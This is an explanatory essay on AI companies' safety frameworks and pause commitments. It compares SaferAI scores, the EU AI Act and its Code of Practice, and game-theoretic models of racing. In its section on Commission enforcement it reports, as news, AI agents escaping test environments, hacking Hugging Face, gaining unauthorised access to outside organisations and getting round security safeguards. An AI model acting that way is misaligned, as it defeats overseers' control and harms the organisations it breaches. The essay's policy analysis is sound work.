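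Google DeepMind's framework gives managers more room to weigh safety against other goals. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, says that the company assesses risk "holistically" and balances "safety with innovation". According to SaferAI, it also formally allows the company to justify a deployment on the grounds that it adds little to the risk already posed by competitors' models, which the previous version did not. Several thresholds also became less precise. Version 2.0 defined one of its thresholds for automated AI research as substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no multiple.

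For models that might pursue their own aims, the company describes its thresholds as "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and doesn't say how much risk it would accept. This is candid, since nobody has a reliable test for such models, but it means the thresholds can't require the company to pause.

Google DeepMind's framework is most specific about protecting a dangerous model from theft, and gives little detail about when the company would stop building one. It matches its thresholds to security levels developed by RAND and explains why each threshold calls for that much protection, which is more than most companies do. But even on security, it only "recommends" the stronger protections.

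### Amazon, Microsoft and xAI

Amazon says it aims to "not expose critical capabilities" that could lead to severe harm. "Expose" seems to mean release, so Amazon could apparently train a model with these capabilities as long as it didn't release it. If a test shows a model exceeds a critical threshold, the testers report it to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and lawyers. Amazon describes its security in more detail than any other company does. But it states only an aim, which is weaker than a promise, and someone still has to decide what the company does after the report arrives.

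Microsoft makes the simplest promise of the six. If it identifies a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause development and deployment until mitigation practices catch up. It makes no exception for competitors or for large benefits. The strength of the promise depends on what counts as sufficient, which Microsoft decides. But Microsoft names senior executives as responsible for managing risk, and its framework is subject to internal audit, so someone outside the team building the model might notice if that team interpreted "sufficiently" too loosely.

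In September 2026 Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability. The ranking resembles Rawls's lexical priority, but it applies to the models and not to the company's managers. A model could follow the code while Microsoft trained a successor that nobody knew how to control. The code doesn't commit Microsoft to pausing, though it might make a pause less necessary by making models safer.

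xAI's clause is the weakest. The company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A shutdown applies to a system that is already running, so the clause doesn't obviously cover training. "Unjustifiable" also brings the benefits back in, because a large enough benefit might justify a material risk. And if managers conclude that a risk is both material and unjustifiable, the clause still says only that they may act.

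### What "may" permits

A commitment is a constraint only if it rules something out. A company that says "We will halt development if a model reaches this level" breaks its commitment if it continues after the model reaches that level. If it says "We may halt development", it complies whether it halts or continues. "We may consider halting" is even weaker, because the company could continue without discussing the matter and still comply. One way to test such a clause is to try to describe an action that would break it. If you can't, the clause only permits what the company could have done anyway.

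xAI's framework shows how easily a promise can turn into a permission. According to SaferAI, the version of February 2025 described what the company "would" do, including notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In August xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places, and the new version says that "we may notify" them. It also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. Someone who skimmed both versions would find the same subjects in both, and might not notice that several obligations had gone.

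Other words also leave room for discretion, such as Microsoft's "sufficiently". Other companies promise to act "as appropriate" or to "develop" safeguards that they haven't yet described. In each case the company decides whether the condition holds, and it makes that decision at a time when stopping would be expensive.

Companies have respectable reasons to keep their frameworks flexible. Nobody knows which safeguards will work on future models, and a rule that requires the wrong ones could waste effort or create false confidence. SaferAI accepts that flexible frameworks may help companies learn to manage risk, but does not consider them suitable for letting outsiders hold companies to account. It adds that outside auditors could provide some accountability without firm public promises, by checking what a company does.

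The law may also encourage vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company can hardly violate a statement that it "may" do something, so its lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may" in a draft, even if nobody at the company intends to do less.

### SaferAI's scores

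SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. One researcher initially scored three of the groups, another initially scored governance, and two more checked all 780 results for consistency. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it addresses it moderately but with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary.

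The overall scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing things their competitors already do. The criteria describe an ideal based on industries with decades more experience, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what is necessary. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still included the general promise to pause that version 3 removed.

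One criterion is whether a company has a policy of pausing development if it can't achieve the required safeguards, and resuming only once it can. No company scored above 50% on this criterion.

| Company | Putting development on hold | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 50% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 33% |
| Meta | 50% | 21% |
| xAI | 50% | 16% |
| G42 | 25% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
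| Amazon | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 20% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 8% |

A company's overall score is a poor guide to its willingness to stop, because the criterion on putting development on hold counts for only about 3% of the total. If Cohere raised its score on this criterion from 0% to 50%, its overall score would rise by less than two points. Google DeepMind is in the top half of the overall ranking but near the bottom on this criterion, while xAI is the other way round.

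Some of the scores are debatable. SaferAI says discretionary language lowers a score, and calls xAI's commitment "heavily hedged". Yet xAI gets the same 50% as OpenAI, which says it will halt development at a defined threshold. SaferAI also writes that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a minimum rate of refusals. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's policy, which, according to METR, sets a limit of 1 in 20 on the restricted questions its models answer. G42 comes third overall, and the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

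### Do constraints score higher?

If constraint wording led to stronger commitments to stop, the frameworks that use it should score higher on putting development on hold. The next table classifies the clause that would determine whether Anthropic and each of the six companies above could go ahead. A clause counts as a constraint if it forbids going ahead when the requirement isn't met, and as balance if it lets managers go ahead because of the benefits or because the added risk is small. It is mixed if it forbids going ahead only under certain conditions that depend on what competitors do.

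| Company | Deciding clause | What it covers | Framing | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Pause if it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" a risk | Training and release | Constraint | 25% |
| Amazon | Aim to "not expose critical capabilities" that could create severe risks | Release | Constraint | 25% |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Withdraw the model and pause training if neither full nor interim safeguards are ready, unless a rival lacks equivalent ones | Release, and training of equally capable models | Mixed | 50% |
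| OpenAI | "Halt further development" at Critical, to a standard it may lower if a rival's is lower | Training at Critical; mainly release at High | Mixed | 50% |
| Meta | Stop if it can't mitigate the risk from a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat | Training at Critical, release at High | Mixed | 50% |
| xAI | "May" shut down a system if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | Systems already running | Balance | 50% |
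| Google DeepMind | Assess risk "holistically", balancing "safety with innovation" | Mainly release | Balance | 10% |

SaferAI's discussion of pausing quotes no clause from G42, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver or Cohere, so the table leaves them out.

The constraint clauses have the lowest average SaferAI score, at 25%, compared with 30% for the balance clauses and 50% for the mixed clauses. This is probably because SaferAI rewards detail. OpenAI and Anthropic describe thresholds, safeguards and procedures at length, and a company that thinks carefully about when it would stop will also think of exceptions. Microsoft can make an unqualified promise in one sentence partly because the promise depends on the word "sufficiently", which leaves all the difficult questions open.

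Classifying the clauses takes judgement, and small changes affect the result. Someone could call Meta's clause a constraint, because it forbids further development once the trigger is met, and Amazon's mixed, because it is only an aim. The constraints would then average about 38% and the mixed clauses about 42%, a negligible difference. With only seven companies, a single score can also change the result. If SaferAI had given xAI 10% for its hedged clause, the balance clauses would average 10% and come clearly last.

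Even a clear pattern would have been weak evidence. To meet the criterion, a framework needs a rule that development must wait until safeguards are ready. Such a rule is itself a precondition, so frameworks that treat safety as a constraint should have been more likely to meet the criterion anyway. The twelve frameworks also borrow from one another, so they provide less evidence than twelve written independently would. For example, OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced how OpenAI chooses which risks to track.

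SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, but other rankings reverse that order. The winter 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on threats from advanced technology, uses 33 indicators across six areas of company practice and rates Google DeepMind above Meta. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on written commitments, since the other two also count things like safety research and published information about models. Google DeepMind may well do more safety work than Meta, even though Meta has promised more clearly to stop.

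A company can also drop a written promise before having to act on it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released its model Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. In August xAI published the final framework without them.

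## What do the EU's risk tiers forbid, and what do they weigh?

xAI could drop its thresholds because its framework was its own document. No company can rewrite the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers according to the harm they could do. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots.

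| Tier | Example | Main rule | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Social scoring | No sale or use | Legislators, in advance |
| High-risk systems (Articles 6 to 49) | Software that screens job applicants | Conformity assessment before sale | Usually the provider |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclose that it is AI | Nobody |
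| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Articles 51 to 55) | The most capable language models | Assess and mitigate the risk | The provider, under the Commission's supervision |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost no new duties | Nobody |

### From bans to labels

Article 5 of the EU AI Act treats safety and fundamental rights as a constraint. For example, an employer may not use AI to read employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not do this even if it would double sales, because higher sales are not one of the exceptions. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

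The Act's high-risk category covers eight listed areas, including education, employment, policing and border control, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to ensure that the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable". In seven of the eight areas, the provider makes that judgment, because Article 43 lets providers carry out the assessment themselves.

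If a company finds that its hiring software rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, it must narrow the gap, decide how much of it is acceptable, test the software against limits it set beforehand, and sign a declaration that the product complies. It can then start selling, although the authorities may investigate later. Article 9 doesn't require the company to consider the software's benefits, but it also doesn't set a number for an acceptable gap, so the company will probably consider how useful the software is when deciding what to accept. This tier is a constraint in form, but the company may set the limit by weighing the software's risks against its benefits.

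Article 50 requires disclosure but doesn't limit risk. Providers must ensure that people are told when they are talking to a machine, and must put machine-readable marks in content their systems generate. Anthropic plans to give users a tool that detects the watermarks in its text, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). A labelled deepfake can comply with Article 50 however much harm it does, though other laws may forbid it.

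The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft. But it doesn't specify how far the provider must reduce the risks, or require the provider to stop if it can't reduce them.

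### Proportionality

EU law has its own test, called proportionality, for whether a public body may restrict what people and companies do. Once a court accepts that a measure has a legitimate aim, it usually asks three questions in order.

1. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve the aim?
2. Necessity: could a less restrictive measure achieve it just as well?
3. Fair balance: are the burdens reasonable compared with what the measure achieves?

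The third step is a form of weighing, but a measure that is harsher than necessary fails at the second step, however large its benefits. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds the constraint that every measure must respect the "essence" of a right, and no benefit can justify violating that essence.

In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice used the test to strike down a law that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The judges accepted that the records could help investigators fight serious crime, and that the law left the essence of privacy intact because it didn't cover the content of messages. But they found that the law went further than was strictly necessary, because it applied even to people with no connection to any crime.

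Legislators applied similar reasoning when they added two prohibitions to the AI Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is suitable because it makes these images harder to produce. But almost any image generator could produce them, so banning every system capable of it would have taken many useful products off the market. The legislators therefore banned systems intended for this purpose, and other systems only if the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. They also excluded cartoons and images made with consent. In the recitals, which explain the law's reasons, they conclude that the bans are a proportionate limit on free expression and the freedom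 to conduct a business.

Even this prohibition allows some risk, because safeguards count as adequate if they demonstrably prevent the abuse or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider may therefore sell an image generator that a determined user could still misuse.

The same test helps explain where the boundaries between the tiers lie. A ban on all hiring software would probably fail the necessity step, because testing and human oversight can reduce discrimination while letting employers keep the software. A label wouldn't be enough, since applicants gain little from knowing that a biased system is an AI. A conformity assessment falls between a ban and a label. The Omnibus moved one of these boundaries by narrowing the definition of a safety component. Legislators thought the old definition could make more systems high-risk than their dangers justified, so they excluded AI used only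 for purposes such as convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger someone.

A precondition puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas proportionality requires the public body to show that its restriction is justified. Both apply in the EU, so a regulator that wants to remove a dangerous model from the market may have to defend its decision in court against the claim that a milder measure would have been enough.

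### Live facial recognition by police

Legislators disagreed about whether to allow exceptions to a ban on live facial recognition in public places. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban, but national governments wanted their police to be able to use the technology in serious cases. Under the compromise in Article 5, police may use it only when strictly necessary for one of three purposes: finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety; or locating a person suspected of a serious crime on a fixed list. The crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

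Suppose police think a kidnapper is about to take a girl through a railway station. They may use live facial recognition to search for her only if national law allows it. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, limit the search in time and place, and get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

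The judge has to weigh the danger to the girl against the effects on everyone else. If 50,000 people pass through the station and the system wrongly matches one in 1,000, the police will get about 50 false alarms in a search for one child. The judge might still allow it, because the girl could die and officers can check each match before acting. But if the police wanted to catch pickpockets, the judge would have to refuse no matter how many thefts the system might prevent, because pickpocketing isn't on the list.

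Article 5 thus constrains which purposes can justify a search and leaves the judge to weigh the rest. This is narrower than a general permission to weigh, because the police can't add purposes of their own. Critics can object that a city has to install cameras and software before it can search for one girl, and that this equipment makes later, wider uses easier. Legislators could then add unarmed robbery to the list, for example, without the city having to install anything new.

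Whether the ban applies also depends on timing. Searching recorded footage is high-risk rather than prohibited, and the police may ask for authorisation up to 48 hours after starting. The Act treats footage searched after a short delay as live, so that police can't evade the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it sets no exact cutoff. National security agencies are outside the Act.

### The Code of Practice's rule on stopping

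The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) contains the stopping rule that Article 55 lacks. Independent experts drafted the Code to give companies a way to show that they comply with the Act, and signing it is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Measure 4.1 requires each company to set its own acceptance criteria. For the main risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or someone gets around its safeguards. These requirements go beyond OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has no Critical threshold for loss of control.

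Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If it can't, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, then before going further it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

This is a precondition, and it puts the burden of proof on the company. If its tests for biological weapons are inconclusive, the company hasn't determined that the risk is acceptable and can't proceed. But a company could set the threshold for its highest tier so high that no model would reach it for years. The Code calls for the company to justify its tiers but gives no outside standard for acceptable risk. It neither lists benefits among the things to consider nor forbids a company to consider them.

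The Code doesn't require a company to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is usually sensible, because a thief would gain little. But the exemption doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, so a model that is weaker overall but better at biology might lose its protection. The exemption also works like a competitor clause, since a rival that publishes a powerful model ends the duty to guard every weaker one. Companies also don't have to give outside evaluators access to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Smaller companies may submit less detailed reports.

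Measure 4.2 makes no exception for a company whose competitors are careless. Those competitors can still influence the company's decision, because the Code lists analyses of other companies' models among the information a company may gather about a risk. The company might conclude from such an analysis that its own model adds little danger.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta didn't sign. The Code is a much firmer promise than xAI's own framework, in which the company says it "may" shut down a system. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it has not accepted the Code's rule on when to proceed.

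The Code's legal force is limited. In the Omnibus, the European Union noted that following a code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. It also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code. Under the original Act, that approval could have given the Code general validity across the EU. So a company that broke Measure 4.2 would not automatically have broken the law. The Commission would have to show that the company had violated Article 55, which requires only that it "assess and mitigate".

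### What the Commission can order

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers designed to be used in sequence. The Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and finally request measures from the company.

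The last power is the closest the EU has to a way of stopping a frontier model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

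The Code and Article 93 give different answers to the six questions about pause commitments.

| | Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | AI Act, Article 93 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stops? | Development, sale or use | Availability in the EU |
| What triggers it? | The company can't determine that the risks are acceptable | The Commission finds a measure "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who decides? | The company | The Commission |
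| What ends it? | Safeguards and a new assessment that finds the risks acceptable | Not specified, though binding commitments can settle the matter |
| Which exceptions? | No duty to secure a model weaker than a downloadable one; less outside testing of "similarly safe" models | Research and testing before a model goes on the market |
| Who can enforce it? | The Commission, but only through the Act's vaguer duties | The Commission, through fines that a court can review |

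Together, the two rules cover more than any company framework does. But the rule that applies to training leaves the decision to the company, and the Commission's power under the other rule mainly concerns the European market. If the Commission withdrew an American model from Europe, its developer could still train and use it in the United States.

### How the Commission has used its powers

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. It asked those whose models pose systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in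 extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission's questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

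Lawyers told reporters that the Act might not apply, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the law doesn't cover the stage at which these agents escaped. The Commission can answer that Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and that the exclusion doesn't apply to a company testing a model it already sells. Both readings have some support in the text, and no court has ruled on the question. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which explicitly covers development, so for now their voluntary commitments cover more than the law clearly does.

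In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). At that point the Commission was still gathering information, which is the mildest of its three powers.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

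The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply to systems in the eight listed areas from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. For AI in products such as lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The European Union gave mainly practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities. Keeping the original date would have raised costs, which legislators thought unjustified. They explicitly cited competitiveness in support of a related change meant to spare companies from complying with two overlapping sets of rules. They also wrote that simpler registration would "strike a better balance" without weakening protection. Companies had objected to the Act more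 broadly. The Decision Magazine's *Europe's AI Act hits its first enforcement phase* reports that Airbus and Mercedes-Benz were among those warning that the Act's demands could erode Europe's competitiveness.

Legislators described the Omnibus as a whole as simplifying the rules "without reducing the level of protection", a version of the complement framing. That is hard to accept for someone whom untested software rejects for a job in early 2027, before the new date. Defenders could reply that without standards, companies would have produced paperwork rather than safer software. But the delay will also have lasting effects. If a company starts selling a hiring system in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply.)

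### Did the law hold better than voluntary promises?

By agreeing to the delay, legislators relaxed a precondition just before it became expensive to follow, as several companies had done. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its security standard days before applying it. But the Commission had to propose the delay publicly, in November 2025, and Parliament and the national governments had to agree to it. They kept the requirement and set new dates. Anthropic could change its standard with a board vote, and in 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause.

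The prohibitions have held better, and legislators have added to them. But few large companies make much money from social scoring or fake nude images, so keeping these bans sacrifices little. The duties for frontier models are a harder test because they cover rich and influential companies. The Omnibus did not change their August 2026 enforcement date, but nobody yet knows whether the duties will hold when the Commission wants to remove a model that millions of Europeans use.

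The law required each of the 27 EU member states to name a single contact point for enforcement by August 2025, but only eight had reported one by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of substantive enforcement"). That is a worse record than the Seoul companies had with their safety frameworks, though a government may need new legislation before it can name an authority.

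The law seems to have strengthened companies' promises. SaferAI listed Mistral AI among the Seoul signatories that had no framework, and by signing the Code, Mistral agreed to write one. Companies also have a practical reason to sign. Christoph points out that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

### Too rigid or too weak?

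Critics who find the Act too rigid argue that compliance costs and slower launches will leave Europe behind in a race where the first company to build human-level AI takes most of the gains. The Decision Magazine makes this case but concedes that Europe may have been behind already because the United States has more capital and China moves faster. The argument is weak against the frontier rules, since most of the companies they cover are American. It is stronger against the high-risk tier, where a small European firm that makes exam-marking software may have to document its risks, data and testing before its first sale. Some systems may escape the high-risk label, such as those that only perform a narrow preparatory task.

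Those who find it too weak object that companies largely judge themselves. In November, two members of the European Parliament, researchers including Stuart Russell, and the research and campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

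These complaints concern different parts of the Act, and the EU could act on both by making the high-risk rules easier for small firms and checking frontier developers more closely. Closer checks would need more staff. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

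## Can one company keep a limit that its competitors do not share?

Even with more staff, the AI Office could do little to stop a company from training a model in the United States or China. A developer that sets itself a strict limit may therefore have to keep it while its competitors have none. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its general promise to pause, arguing that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones set the pace of development.

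### The collective action argument

In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if they all did something, but each has a reason not to do it alone. The argument against a lone pause has three premises.

1. Rivals would not slow down if the careful company did.
2. The careful company's lead makes the world safer.
3. A pause sends no useful signal to rivals or governments.

If all three are true, a company that pauses alone removes only the danger from its own models and gives up a lead that was protecting everyone.

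The first premise is too strong as a general claim. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence on the day Anthropic announced its delay. But OpenAI's own delay came after one of its models had got round security safeguards, so it wasn't copying a rival. Google DeepMind showed no sign of joining them. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Anthropic's announcement. Two delays are also little evidence of what rivals would do if a company stopped for a year.

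The second premise is partly right. A company that is ahead can take extra time over safeguards without falling behind. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up half of a three-month lead. A leading company can also set an example, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

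He concedes, however, that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company that is behind can still set an example, though a less powerful one. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing leads others to race towards superintelligence too. A lead gives a company time for safeguards only if the company is willing to give up some of that lead, which is a problem for anyone who cites the lead as a reason never to pause.

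Amodei's story about recruits also counts against the third premise, since rivals that copy one safety practice might copy another. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that pausing AI research would signal seriousness to China. A signal is more convincing when sending it harms the sender, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay. Investors may have liked other parts of the announcement, but they evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. This makes the delay a weaker signal, but it also makes it harder to claim that no company can afford to pause.

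### Two games

A small game shows when a company could rely on its rival to pause. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to pause or continue. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to pause, A should pause too, because 4 is better than 3. If A expects B to continue, A should continue, because 2 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

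In a stag hunt, a conditional promise can hold. If A says, "I'll pause if you do," and B pauses, A has no reason to break its word. The difficulty is that A may not trust B to pause. If q is the probability that B pauses, pausing is worth 4q to A and continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so A should pause only if q is above two-thirds. More rivals make a pause harder to achieve. If A had five rivals, deciding independently, and one holdout were enough to spoil the pause, each would have to be about 92% likely to join.

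If the 3 is changed to 5, each company's best outcome is to continue while the other pauses. A should then continue whether B pauses (5 is better than 4) or continues (2 is better than 0). B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 2, when they could have had 4 by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The conditional promise fails because A gains by breaking it as soon as B has paused.

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ in whether a company would rather share a pause or win while its rival waits. A company that thinks reckless development could destroy it along with everyone else is probably in the stag hunt. One that thinks the danger is small and the winner will take most of the market is in the prisoner's dilemma.

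A government can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the other game by fining any company that continues while the other pauses. A fine of 2 would reduce that company's payoff from 5 to 3. Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can also help if each company stops cooperating for good once the other cheats. A company that cheats then gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in every later round, so cheating is worthwhile only if it values each round less than a third as much as the one before. But a company may not care about later rounds if it thinks one good lead could settle the race.

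Public statements don't show which game the companies are in. Even in the stag hunt, a company that intends to continue would like its rival to pause, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990. So when a chief executive calls on the industry to slow down, rivals need a way to check what that executive's company does. Anthropic accepted this when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. According to Scientific American, it said the leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he doubted that Anthropic's suggestion was "a genuine call to slow down".

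### The race to the precipice

The games treat a pause as all or nothing, but companies can also compete by cutting back on safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models this as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s.

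A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, and would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the rival. Overtaking therefore pays whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

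s = Δ/e

or 1, if Δ/e is higher than that. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead reduces this to 60%, and so does halving the enmity. The model therefore supports the claim that a lead can make the leader safer. But it also means that rivals could get the same benefit by caring less about who wins, for example because they had agreed to share the profits.

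Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, each choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both capabilities, the average falls to about 0.33, because teams that find they are close cut their safety sharply. Adding competitors is also dangerous. With five teams that know nobody's capability, the safety level falls to 0.2.

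Companies in a stag hunt can still be open about whether they have paused, which is what their rivals need to know, without revealing how good their models are. Outside evaluators could report on the pause and keep the rest confidential.

The model simplifies the race to one winner and one possible disaster. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, which defenders of the complement framing would dispute. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, studies a longer race in which developers copy whoever is doing well. When someone can win quickly, developers who ignore safety do better than the others but leave society worse off. When the race is long, private and public interests conflict only under some conditions, and strict rules can keep developers from taking worthwhile risks. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2022), by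 some of the same researchers, finds that when a few participants have much more influence than others, changing the behaviour of those few can change everyone's. This finding gives some support to the Race to the Top, although these are simulations with invented payoffs.

### How marginal risk adds up

A company that can't rely on its rivals to stop may fall back on marginal risk reasoning, which can let every company proceed while the total risk rises.

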